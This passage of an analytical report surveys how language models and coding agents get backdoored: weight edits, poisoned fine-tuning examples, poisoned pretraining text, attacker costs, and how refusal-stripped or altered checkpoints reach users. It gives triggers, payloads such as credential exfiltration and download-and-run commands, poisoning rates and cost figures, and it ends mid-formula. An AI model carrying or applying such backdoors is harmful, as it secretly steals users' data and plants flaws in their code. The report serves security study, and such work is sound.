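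Even so, the discovery lowers the skill an attacker needs. Editing individual neurons used to require understanding a model's internals well enough to design the edit and write the software. Zeng and colleagues conclude from their own experience that coding assistants lower the practical barriers to these attacks. An attacker who has read the paper can also skip the discovery and ask an assistant to help with the engineering.

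Even a skilled attacker has to change the weights before someone uses them, either by publishing an altered checkpoint or by gaining access to an organisation's own copy. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to gain that access, and reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the firm Exabeam, told ITPro that the research warrants preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

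### Fixed tokens and planted instructions

BadSeek changes a model's first layer so that the rest of the model receives a false instruction, while Lazarus changes the last layer to force particular tokens into the output. The Lazarus edit is also much smaller. Seven neurons in BadSeek's base model would have 7 × 3 × 3,584 = 75,264 weights, or about 0.03% of a single layer.

BadSeek can adapt its payload to the task, for example by putting a script tag in the right place in a web page that Shankar never saw. A Lazarus neuron adds the same token each time, so the method suits a fixed command much better than a subtle flaw that must fit someone else's program.

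But unlike BadSeek, Lazarus doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. A model trained to refuse malicious requests might refuse BadSeek's planted one, but Lazarus acts after the other layers have finished and can outweigh their effect on the output. Lazarus also lacks BadSeek's planted system prompt, which the model could reveal. The edits are easier to find in the weights, where the researchers' own detector identified most of the edited checkpoints from a few unusual neurons.

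## Backdoors made by fine-tuning on poisoned examples

BadSeek and Lazarus both require some knowledge of a model's internal layers. An attacker without that knowledge can use ordinary fine-tuning to train the model on a set of examples, some of which are poisoned. A poisoned example has the trigger in the request and the payload in the answer. The attacker can use the same software that companies use to adapt models to their own work. Researchers have attacked coding models this way since at least 2021.

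### How examples teach a condition

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the answer in each example. Suppose the poisoned examples are web page requests that include a certain phrase and are answered with insecure code, while the ordinary examples are similar requests without the phrase, answered with sound code. The model can fit both groups only if its answer depends on the phrase. The ordinary examples are therefore part of the attack, because they teach the model not to produce insecure code when the phrase is absent.

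A small calculation shows what happens when there are too few of them. Take *m* poisoned and *n* ordinary examples of the same kind of task, and a model whose answers don't depend on the trigger at all. It produces the payload with the same probability *q* every time. The usual training penalty for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so the total is

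penalty = −*m* ln *q* − *n* ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is lowest at *q* = *m*/(*m* + *n*). With ten examples of each kind, a model that ignores the trigger does best by inserting the payload half the time, for a penalty of 13.9. Learning the trigger perfectly would reduce that penalty to zero. With ten poisoned examples and 90 ordinary ones, the possible reduction rises to 32.5, and with only one ordinary example it falls to 3.4. With no ordinary examples it is zero, because a model that always inserts the payload already fits the data perfectly.

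A rule learned from too few ordinary examples therefore tends to leak: the payload also appears without the trigger. Real models leak less than the calculation implies, because they start with a strong tendency to write normal code and training may stop before overcoming it. The calculation also assumes that the ordinary examples resemble the poisoned ones. A thousand questions about geography would do little to teach a model to write sound web pages when the trigger phrase is absent.

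A poisoned model can also change in ways unrelated to the payload. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data. The backdoors made the models comply with requests they should refuse, or slanted the tone of their answers. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly differed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the backdoored models scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than the clean ones. A tester might notice such a shift but would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

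### Attacks on code completion

The early attacks targeted code completion, in which a model suggests the next lines as a programmer types. In these studies, the attacker puts poisoned files in public code repositories and waits for someone else to fine-tune a model on them.

Schuster and colleagues introduced the attack in 2021 against models such as GPT-2, writing the insecure code openly in the poisoned files. Aghakhani and colleagues made the files harder to spot with two versions of the attack. Covert hides the insecure code in comments, which scanners generally skip. TrojanPuzzle does the same but also leaves out part of the code, and the model has to fill the gap with a word from the programmer's own file. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented CodeBreaker, which puts the insecure code back into the program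 itself, disguised to get past scanners.

Yan and colleagues also re-ran the earlier attacks, using a refined version of Schuster's, so that all of them can be compared on one model. They fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen-Multi, an open model from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) came from the attacker. Twenty of those were unaltered, and the other 140 were seven copies each of 20 poisoned files. The payload builds web pages without neutralising code typed in by a visitor, which lets one visitor run a program in another's browser.

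For the test, they cut off 40 files just before the relevant line and asked the model for ten suggestions per file, with and without the trigger. The table gives the share of the 400 suggestions that contained a working payload, after one and after three passes through the training data.

| Attack and trigger | With trigger, 1 pass | With trigger, 3 passes | Without trigger, 1 pass | Without trigger, 3 passes |
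|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster's attack (refined), comment | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Covert, comment | 6.3% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| TrojanPuzzle, comment | 3.5% | 11.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| CodeBreaker, comment | 44.5% | 30.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| CodeBreaker, arbitrary line of code | 43.3% | 38.3% | 18.3% | 3.8% |
| CodeBreaker, common line of code | 39.3% | 28.3% | 8.0% | 2.5% |

Attacks succeeded less than half as often when the attackers hid the payload in comments, but CodeBreaker's attack succeeded about as often as Schuster's. All of these rates are slightly inflated because the researchers tried three settings for how randomly the model picks its words and reported the highest result.

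The last two rows show the payload appearing without its trigger. This happened in up to 18.3% of untriggered suggestions when the trigger was a line that loads a program library, but almost never when it was a distinctive comment. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble treating such a line as special because the line looks like the normal code in its training data. Further training reduced the 18.3% rate to 3.8% and lowered the success rate with the trigger by only five points. The model seems to have learned the insecure code quickly and taken longer to learn when to use it.

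The 140 poisoned files were only 0.2% of the fine-tuning data, but they were probably more than half of the examples that showed the model how to build web pages. Yan and colleagues drew their ordinary data from 432,243 files, of which 536 used the safe method, so a random sample of about 80,000 would contain roughly 100 of those. An attacker who wanted to corrupt a more common task, such as opening a file, would presumably need many more poisoned files.

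Explicit triggers also make the attack easier in tests than in real life, where the attacker has to hope that a programmer will type the right phrase. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues removed the explicit triggers and used the programming task itself as the trigger. When they asked for 50 suggestions each time, the chance that at least one was insecure averaged about 39% for the version of CodeBreaker in the table. A programmer who looks at only one or two suggestions would face a much smaller risk.

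The poisoning did not noticeably worsen the model's ordinary performance. The model made predictions on 10,000 other Python files about as well as a model fine-tuned on clean data, and the two scored similarly on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. But a model of this size solves few HumanEval problems even without poisoning, so its score could not have dropped much.

### The demonstrations of 2026

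In demonstrations published in 2026, the attacker fine-tunes a model and passes it on. Unlike Schuster's attacker, this one can test the backdoor before releasing the model.

Katie Paxton-Fear's demonstration got the most press. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, a code-scanning software company. In July she described on X how she had poisoned an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends, she first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model switch to different JavaScript coding conventions, even when told not to. That worked, so she tried a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The whole job took about an hour and cost less than $100. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, a report on the Russian site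 SecurityLab, adds that the behaviour carried over to new requests and unfamiliar subject areas.

The cost and the time are believable, since BadSeek and Lazarus needed similarly little. It is harder to judge what Paxton-Fear's model had learned, because neither Digital Trends nor Antipov names the model, gives a success rate or says how many ordinary examples she used.

They don't mention a trigger either. A French report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes the technique in general as planting behaviours that appear only under specific conditions, which fits the usual meaning of a backdoor. But if the model wrote vulnerable code in response to all kinds of requests, as Antipov's account might suggest, it had simply become a bad coding model, and ten examples with no ordinary ones mixed in could well produce that. Anyone who read its code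 carefully would have many chances to find the flaw. It would be more impressive if ten examples had taught the model to write vulnerable code only under a chosen condition.

Chaos Labs, a risk-management company, backdoored Qwen3-0.6B, a very small general-purpose model. According to Goldberg's *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, the request "summarize today's meetings" triggers the backdoor. The model then outputs instructions for its harness, a program called Pi, to collect passwords, other credentials and the session record and send them to an outside address. The team fine-tuned the model with LoRA and merged the adapter into the weights, so, as with BadSeek, there was no additional file. They left Pi unchanged.

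Goldberg gives little evidence that the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger. He says that the model then behaves "(relatively) normally", but his examples are questions such as the capital of France, which are very different from the trigger. He reports no rates and no tests of similar requests, such as summarising yesterday's meetings or today's emails, which would be more informative. An office worker might also type the trigger on the first morning of using the model, which would then send the data instead of answering. Goldberg calls his approach naive and expects a serious attacker to choose a rarer trigger, or a condition such as access to valuable credentials.

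Two other demonstrations came somewhat closer to that kind of condition. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, published by the security company AISLE, Mada used LoRA to backdoor five open-weight models with different architectures. The trigger was the context the model was working in, and the payload was malicious code for specific software projects. Success on all five is evidence that the method doesn't depend on a quirk of one model family.

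David Kaplan, who leads AI security work at the company Origin, used a subject area as the trigger. Antipov reports that when the model worked on drug development, it stole data by emailing it out without telling the user. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) argues, as Shankar did, that running a model locally doesn't make it safe, and stresses the tools an agent has access to.

None of these four demonstrations is a peer-reviewed measurement. Semgrep and AISLE sell security products, and Chaos Labs and Origin also have a commercial interest in the subject. Such interests affect what gets published, since a company has little reason to write up a backdoor that leaked or failed to fire. The reported results are still plausible, because fine-tuning is understood well enough that a working backdoor is unsurprising.

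Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) is more restrained than much of the coverage of Paxton-Fear's test, and accepts that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects to the essay on other grounds and points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new checksum, so it cannot affect people who stay with the original release. This holds for all four demonstrations, each of which altered a model after its release. It is less help to people who want a fine-tuned version for its promised improvement at a particular job.

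### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Digital Trends also reports that Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. A plausible reason is that larger models generally learn more from each example. If she is right, backdoors should get easier to plant as open models grow.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested the idea under controlled conditions in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a peer-reviewed AAAI conference paper. They used the same procedure to fine-tune 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each model received 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. One of the three datasets contained a code backdoor based on the year trigger from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents*, with 2024 in the ordinary examples and 2025 in the poisoned ones. The other two datasets taught the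 models to answer harmful requests and to adopt a political slant.

The researchers measured what each model had learned by how much its answers' scores rose after fine-tuning. For harmful requests and political slant, larger models learned significantly more by the end of training. Larger models also tended to learn more of the code backdoor, but this trend was weaker, with a slope of 0.024 for each unit of the logarithm of model size. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would score about 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. If size made no difference, a slope at least that far from zero would occur about 13% of the time. Bowen and colleagues call this part of the evidence "inconclusive but suggestive".

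The exception was Google's Gemma-2 family, whose larger versions seemed to be less susceptible. When the researchers left it out, the trend for the code backdoor became significant after every pass through the data except the first, where it was borderline. This is weak evidence, because they already knew that Gemma-2 didn't fit the trend when they removed it. It is also doubtful that Gemma-2 reverses the trend for code. The researchers put the probability of a reversal above 90% after every pass for the other two datasets, but between 36% and 75% for the code backdoor, depending on the pass. The smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually easy to poison for its size, which could explain some of the reversal even if the larger ones aren't especially robust.

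OpenAI's closed models, which the researchers fine-tuned through the company's service, don't fit the claim well either. Of the four they tried, only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor to any real extent, and only when 2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. GPT-4o, presumably the larger model, did not.

Paxton-Fear may well be right about the models she tried, but the best available comparison does not establish her claim as a general rule for code backdoors. A difference of 0.06 for ten times the size would matter less to an attacker than the choice of trigger or examples. Apart from clean controls, Bowen and colleagues also tested nothing below 0.5% poisoned data. They note that an outsider who plants material on the web for a developer to collect might manage a share orders of magnitude smaller.

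## Backdoors that enter through pretraining data

A backdoor can enter a model during pretraining. The model's publisher can add any text to the pretraining corpus, which is far too large for anyone to read. An outsider can only put text on the web and hope that a developer collects it.

Suppose an attacker writes documents in which a strange string of characters always comes just before the same command, and the string appears nowhere else in the corpus. Training pushes the model to predict the command after the string, because this improves its predictions on the attacker's documents. The rest of the corpus does little to undo this association because it never contains the string. This clean text also serves the same purpose as the ordinary examples in a fine-tuning attack.

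### How an outsider's text reaches a corpus

One way to plant a backdoor is through Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and most developers train on. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open model, so the paper estimates that an attacker could alter about 0.27% of that corpus. Newer corpora draw on much more of the web, and Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in OLMo's more recent one.

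Comment sections are another way in, which Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined step by step. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most pretraining text. When they replaced comments in saved pages with their own text, 71.9% of the insertions survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of the pages with surviving insertions, 5.5% passed the filters that remove spam, other languages and poor writing. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus is therefore

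0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 250/0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. A spammer could manage that, but the attack may be harder than this estimate suggests. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, which may block automated comments, and they tested only one developer's filters. Their insertions were also much shorter than the poisoned documents in the experiments below, averaging fewer than 40 words.

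A publisher doesn't face these odds, because it can add its documents after the filtering. It also has less need to poison pretraining data, since it could plant a backdoor more easily by fine-tuning. Poisoning the pretraining data would mainly help it deny responsibility, because a poisoned document in a web corpus doesn't show who put it there.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of a pretraining attack depends on the share of the corpus that the attacker controls. Researchers used to describe these attacks by that share. If it determined success, larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

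The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens that served as a gibberish payload. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all, including smaller ones trained on half or double the standard amount of text.

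They measured gibberish by perplexity. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens of a text, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n* )

A perplexity of 50 means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

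The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. When Souly and colleagues kept the model the same size and halved or doubled the clean text, the attack still succeeded after about the same number of poisoned documents. This suggests that extra clean text does little to weaken the rule, even without a larger model that might learn more from each document.

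The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Gibberish was a convenient payload because the researchers could measure it right after pretraining. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they could have measured vulnerable code reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code. Anthropic cautions that code backdoors might not follow the same pattern, since earlier work found them harder to plant than gibberish. It adds that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting any text into a corpus than by the number of documents.

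Zhang and colleagues had already found that a backdoor's survival depends heavily on its payload. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens and then trained them on clean conversations to be helpful and safe. A backdoor meant to make the model output gibberish survived when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, but one meant to make it comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive even at 0.1%.

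### A command that survived later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues, including several researchers from the two earlier studies, tested a payload that matters more to users of coding agents. It was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. As with BadSeek's script tag, the attacker can change the script later.

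They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 100 billion tokens of web text. Then they turned each one into a command-line agent in three stages, all with clean data. First, they fine-tuned it on more than 140,000 examples of command-line work, general requests and safe answers. Next, they used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer the safer of two answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted 200 command-line tasks and they rewarded it for correct solutions.

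The researchers worded the poison in two ways. "Demonstrations" were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. "Declarations" were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the rule as fact. The trigger was either a string of unusual characters in a message or log attached to an unrelated task, or any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers.

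The table gives the results for declarations after all three stages, with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned. The researchers collected 32 responses to each of about 1,000 prompts and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model size | Responses with the payload | Prompts with the payload in at least one of 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% |
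| File path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Unusual string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Unusual string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Unusual string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The study's headline figure of about 92% comes from the last column. The ordinary attack success rate, which counts each response separately, is 50.9%. Hu and colleagues prefer the higher figure because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But 32 attempts at the same prompt are not equivalent to 32 different encounters. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of producing the payload in each response, 32 responses would include it at least once for 1 − 0.982³² ≈ 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts.

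Hu and colleagues counted a success when the response contained the command, whereas Syros and colleagues required the command to run and have its effect. The looser criterion probably makes little difference here, because a second model judged that 98.5% of the sampled payloads for the file path and 93.7% for the unusual string would have downloaded and run the script.

Declarations worked much better than demonstrations. With demonstrations, the largest model produced the payload at least once for only 3.2% of file-path prompts and 0.0% of unusual-string prompts. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that clean conversations overwrite an imitated reply more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. Declarations may also be harder to filter out, because they don't need a conversation format that a filter could detect.

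The backdoor was often weak until the clean fine-tuning began. For the largest model and the unusual string, the share of prompts that produced the payload at least once rose from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1% after the first fine-tuning stage. A pretrained model hasn't yet learned to answer requests with commands, so anyone who tested it then could easily underestimate the danger.

The gap between 92.7% for file paths and 10.5% for the unusual string may overstate the danger of file paths, because the two triggers came with different tasks. The file-path prompts were requests to set up software, and running a downloaded script is a natural way to do that. The researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything from the prompts containing the unusual string.

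The reported false-trigger rates are very low. After the later training, the poisoned models never produced the payload on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. On the unusual-string tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of responses. The equivalent check for file paths would use the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, but the researchers don't report one. Only models trained on the poisoned data produced the payload, but it is less clear how closely this behavior was tied to the word "anthropic".

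Performance on clean tasks did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. They produced the exact reference command for 11.5% of the standard requests, against 11.9% for the clean model. All of these models are weak agents by 2026 standards.

### Counting documents and tokens

A poisoning rate combines three numbers:

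rate = documents × tokens per document ÷ tokens in the corpus

Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates, down to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens out of 100 billion. They used 2,500 documents at that rate, so each had about 200 tokens. The 0.1% rate would take 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of the same length. This agrees with their method of generating declarations, which combined 10,000 topics with 50 writing styles.

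| Experiment | Documents | Tokens per document | Poisoned tokens | Corpus | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 250 | 1,680 | 420,000 | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 1,680 | 420,000 | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| Hu and colleagues, lowest rate at 4 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens with the unusual string | 2,500 | about 200 | 500,000 | 100 billion | 0.0005% |
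| Hu and colleagues, main experiments | about 500,000 | about 200 | 100 million | 100 billion | 0.1% |

In a single training run at the 0.0005% rate, the unusual string triggered the payload at least once for 1.4% of prompts after all the later training. That amounted to about 22 of 32,000 responses, or 0.07%. The same tasks without the trigger produced no payloads, so the backdoor had probably survived in some form. But the success rate with 50,000 documents was no higher, at 0.8% of prompts, which suggests that chance differences between runs are as large as the effect.

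The command backdoor failed completely in all five of Hu and colleagues' runs with 250 documents. This is consistent with the earlier study because Souly and colleagues counted any sufficiently random output as success, while a command has to contain the right address and syntax. Souly and colleagues also tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues tested for the command after three further training stages. The later training can't fully explain the difference, since the gibberish backdoor planted by Zhang and colleagues survived two similar stages.

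The 2,500 short documents contained only about a fifth more text than the 250 long ones, so the difference in effort is smaller than the tenfold difference in document count suggests.

Souly and colleagues claimed that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow, not that 250 is enough for every payload. A command backdoor could need far more documents and that number could still stay roughly constant, but the October experiments don't settle whether it does. With 50,000 documents and the unusual string, 0.6% of prompts produced the payload in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The corpora differed in size, and each figure comes from one run.

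An outsider's task would depend greatly on whether a backdoor requires a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. Poisoning 0.1% of Qwen2.5-Coder's 5.5 trillion training tokens would take 27.5 million documents of 200 tokens each. If the number of documents matters instead, about 500,000 might be enough. Getting that many into the training data would still mean attempts on some 385 million web pages, at the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments.

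The effect of model size is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues found that the attack generally grew stronger with size, and they expect models far larger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and found the reverse after fine-tuning on clean data. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while their largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept under 15%. Because they planted an opinion with no trigger and used smaller models than Hu and colleagues, neither result settles what would happen in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

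The October study answers only part of Anthropic's question about code. Its payload is always the same command, which a model can memorise. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining data can teach a coding agent to write a new vulnerability tailored to each program it edits.

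## What an attacker needs: money, skill, access and users

An attacker can change selected weights in a finished model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples, or plant poisoned text in pretraining data. Almost anyone can afford the computing for the first two. A dependable backdoor costs more, and a third-party attacker also has to find people who will run the altered model.

### What the computing costs

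Shankar trained BadSeek in half an hour on one A6000 graphics card. In November 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed that card for rent at $0.59 an hour, so the training would cost

0.5 hours × $0.59 per hour = $0.295

or about 30 cents. The company also has a cheaper tier, at $0.33 an hour according to Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPUs from $0.59/hr*, which would bring the cost down to 17 cents. Shankar may have paid a different rate in early 2025 and probably needed more than one attempt, but even twenty attempts would come to about $6. His labour was worth far more. He writes in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* that he trained the model over a weekend.

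The table compares the three routes. Its prices are for computing only, at Runpod's November rates, except for Paxton-Fear's own figure.

| | Changing selected weights | Fine-tuning on poisoned examples | Poisoning pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the model to alter and pass on | The same, or a way into another developer's training data | Web pages that a developer will collect, or control of the corpus |
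| Data | BadSeek: 73 pairs of prompts. Lazarus: 23 to about 2,400 examples, plus data for choosing neurons | Paxton-Fear: ten poisoned examples. Syros and colleagues: about 1,200 | 250 documents for gibberish, about 500,000 in the main tests of a command |
| Computing time | BadSeek: 30 minutes. Lazarus: unknown | Paxton-Fear: about an hour for the whole job. Syros and colleagues: unknown | None for an outsider; about 5,340 card-hours to rehearse on a small model |
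| Price | BadSeek: $0.30. Lazarus: $43 for each day on an A100 | Paxton-Fear: under $100. Syros and colleagues: $1.79 an hour, then $7 to $32 an hour | The cost of posting the text; about $9,600 for the rehearsal |
| Expertise | Some knowledge of a model's layers | Ordinary fine-tuning; more for a coding agent | Automated posting for an outsider, a pretraining team for a publisher |
| Measurement of success | BadSeek: none. Lazarus: thousands of recorded runs, few of them free-running | Paxton-Fear: no published rate. Syros and colleagues: live runs, 20 per repository | Repeated training runs and many prompts, but only small models |

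An outsider who poisons pretraining data pays nothing for training, because the developer does it. But the outsider can't cheaply find out in advance whether the poison will work, since a rehearsal means pretraining a model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The largest model that Hu and colleagues poisoned had 4 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens, so it needed about

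6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹¹) = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations.

An A100 card performs at most 312 trillion such operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one card would need about 5,340 hours, at $1.79 an hour. The same method puts the cost of training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on its 5.5 trillion tokens at about $1 million. A publisher pays for that training anyway, so adding poisoned documents costs it almost nothing extra.

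### From a demonstration to a dependable backdoor

A demonstration only has to produce the payload in front of an audience, but a real attacker's backdoor has to work in strangers' projects without leaking or making the model worse at its job. The best evidence of what this takes comes from Syros and colleagues, who fine-tuned two small coding agents.

One demonstration started with recordings of a much larger model, with 122 billion parameters, correctly solving about 2,400 programming tasks in the coding harness Claude Code. With about 600 poisoned recordings, the attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs on tasks like those in the training data, but in only 33% to 63% on average in unfamiliar repositories. With about 1,200, the success rate in unfamiliar repositories rose to between 84% and 95%. An attacker who tested only on familiar tasks would have stopped too early and released an unreliable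 backdoor. Similarly, a demonstration that reports only a few successes on the attacker's own examples doesn't show that the backdoor works reliably on other tasks.

The fine-tuning also made the models worse at clean tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and the larger model's from 54.3% to 47.4%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to try to repair the damage. This required four graphics cards at once, while the fine-tuning had needed one. The smaller model recovered to 40.9%, but the larger one finished at 47.3%, seven points below its original score.

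Syros and colleagues say that the repair recovers "most or all" of the loss. For the larger model, this depends on leaving out runs that hit the time limit, which narrows the gap to 57.9% against 59.2%. A user whose agent ran out of time would probably count the run as a failure. Still, the loss need not arouse suspicion, because the paper cites earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores on agent tasks by about five points.

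They conclude that backdooring a coding agent takes a more complex attack than backdooring a chat model. They infer this from earlier studies of chat models and did not attack one themselves for comparison. The conclusion also applies mainly to fine-tuning, since Lazarus did little measured harm to clean-task performance without a reinforcement-learning stage. The extra effort may therefore come from retraining an agent on long recordings more than from any general protection that agents have.

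Testing that a backdoor is narrow can cost more than planting it. If *n* ordinary runs produce no payload, the highest false-trigger rate *r* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*r*.

Suppose again that the trigger appears in one session out of a thousand. The false-trigger rate should then be below 0.1%, and showing this takes about 3,000 ordinary runs without a payload. If each run took the full ten minutes that Syros and colleagues allowed, 3,000 runs would take 500 hours and cost $295 on an A6000, a thousand times the price of training BadSeek. A careful amateur could still afford this, and the real cost would probably be lower, because many runs finish early and one card can handle several at once.

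### How much skill it takes

Money is therefore a weaker barrier than skill, and skill may not remain a strong barrier either. Removing refusals from open-weight models, for example, was once a specialist technique but quickly became a simple tool. Alice (2026), a report by an AI safety research group, explains that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a single direction in its internal state. Someone who finds that direction can remove it, a technique known as abliteration.

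Removing a model's refusals used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI laboratory, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A free program called Heretic now does it after two lines of instructions, sometimes within minutes, and one interviewee said a $400 laptop was enough.

A backdoor is harder to package this way. The program only has to find the refusal direction, which already exists in the model. For a backdoor, the attacker has to choose a trigger and a payload, and someone has to test that they work. But existing fine-tuning software handles much of the engineering, and coding assistants can help with the rest. Syros and colleagues expect the barrier to fall for agents too.

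### Finding people to run an altered model

A third party has to persuade people to run an altered checkpoint, and many of them already have a practical reason to want one. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.6-27B needs about 54 gigabytes of memory, but a top consumer graphics card such as the RTX 5090 has only 32. At half a byte per weight, the model shrinks to 13.5 gigabytes and fits easily. Users can compress a model themselves, but downloading a copy that a stranger has compressed is easier. Zeng and colleagues observe that the checkpoint behind a self-hosted agent is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version from a public hub, though they don't estimate how often.

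An advertised improvement could also attract users. Syros and colleagues' smaller backdoored model scored 35.6% on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.0% for the original. An uploader could truthfully advertise that gain and leave out the model's slightly lower score on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers did not release their models, so their experiment can't show how many people would have believed the advertisement or cared about it.

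Downloads of refusal-stripped models are better evidence that people will run a stranger's modified weights. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, an investigation that the Financial Times and Alice published in May 2026 reported over 3,500 model variants made with Heretic and 13 million downloads. The Insider, a Russian news site, attributes both figures to Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. He also told the Financial Times that he had stripped the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, so an altered version can appear while interest in a new model is highest.

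Alice separately counted more than 4,800 models tagged "abliterated" on Hugging Face, with over 3.5 million downloads. That is an average of about 730 downloads per model, compared with 3,700 in Weidmann's figures. The counts cover different sets of models, and Weidmann has an interest in his program looking popular. Neither count shows how many people downloaded the models, because one person or automated system can download the same file many times.

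Even the lower count suggests that many people accept weights from someone other than the original publisher. It is weaker evidence about coding models, because a refusal-stripped model does things the original won't, while a fine-tuned coding model may score only a few points higher on a benchmark. Some users apparently accept worse performance to get a model that doesn't refuse. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently. A user who expects this might also overlook odd behaviour caused by a backdoor.

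Downloads are only the first factor in how much damage a backdoor does. A rough formula for the number of people it reaches is

victims = *D* × *u* × *t* × *s*

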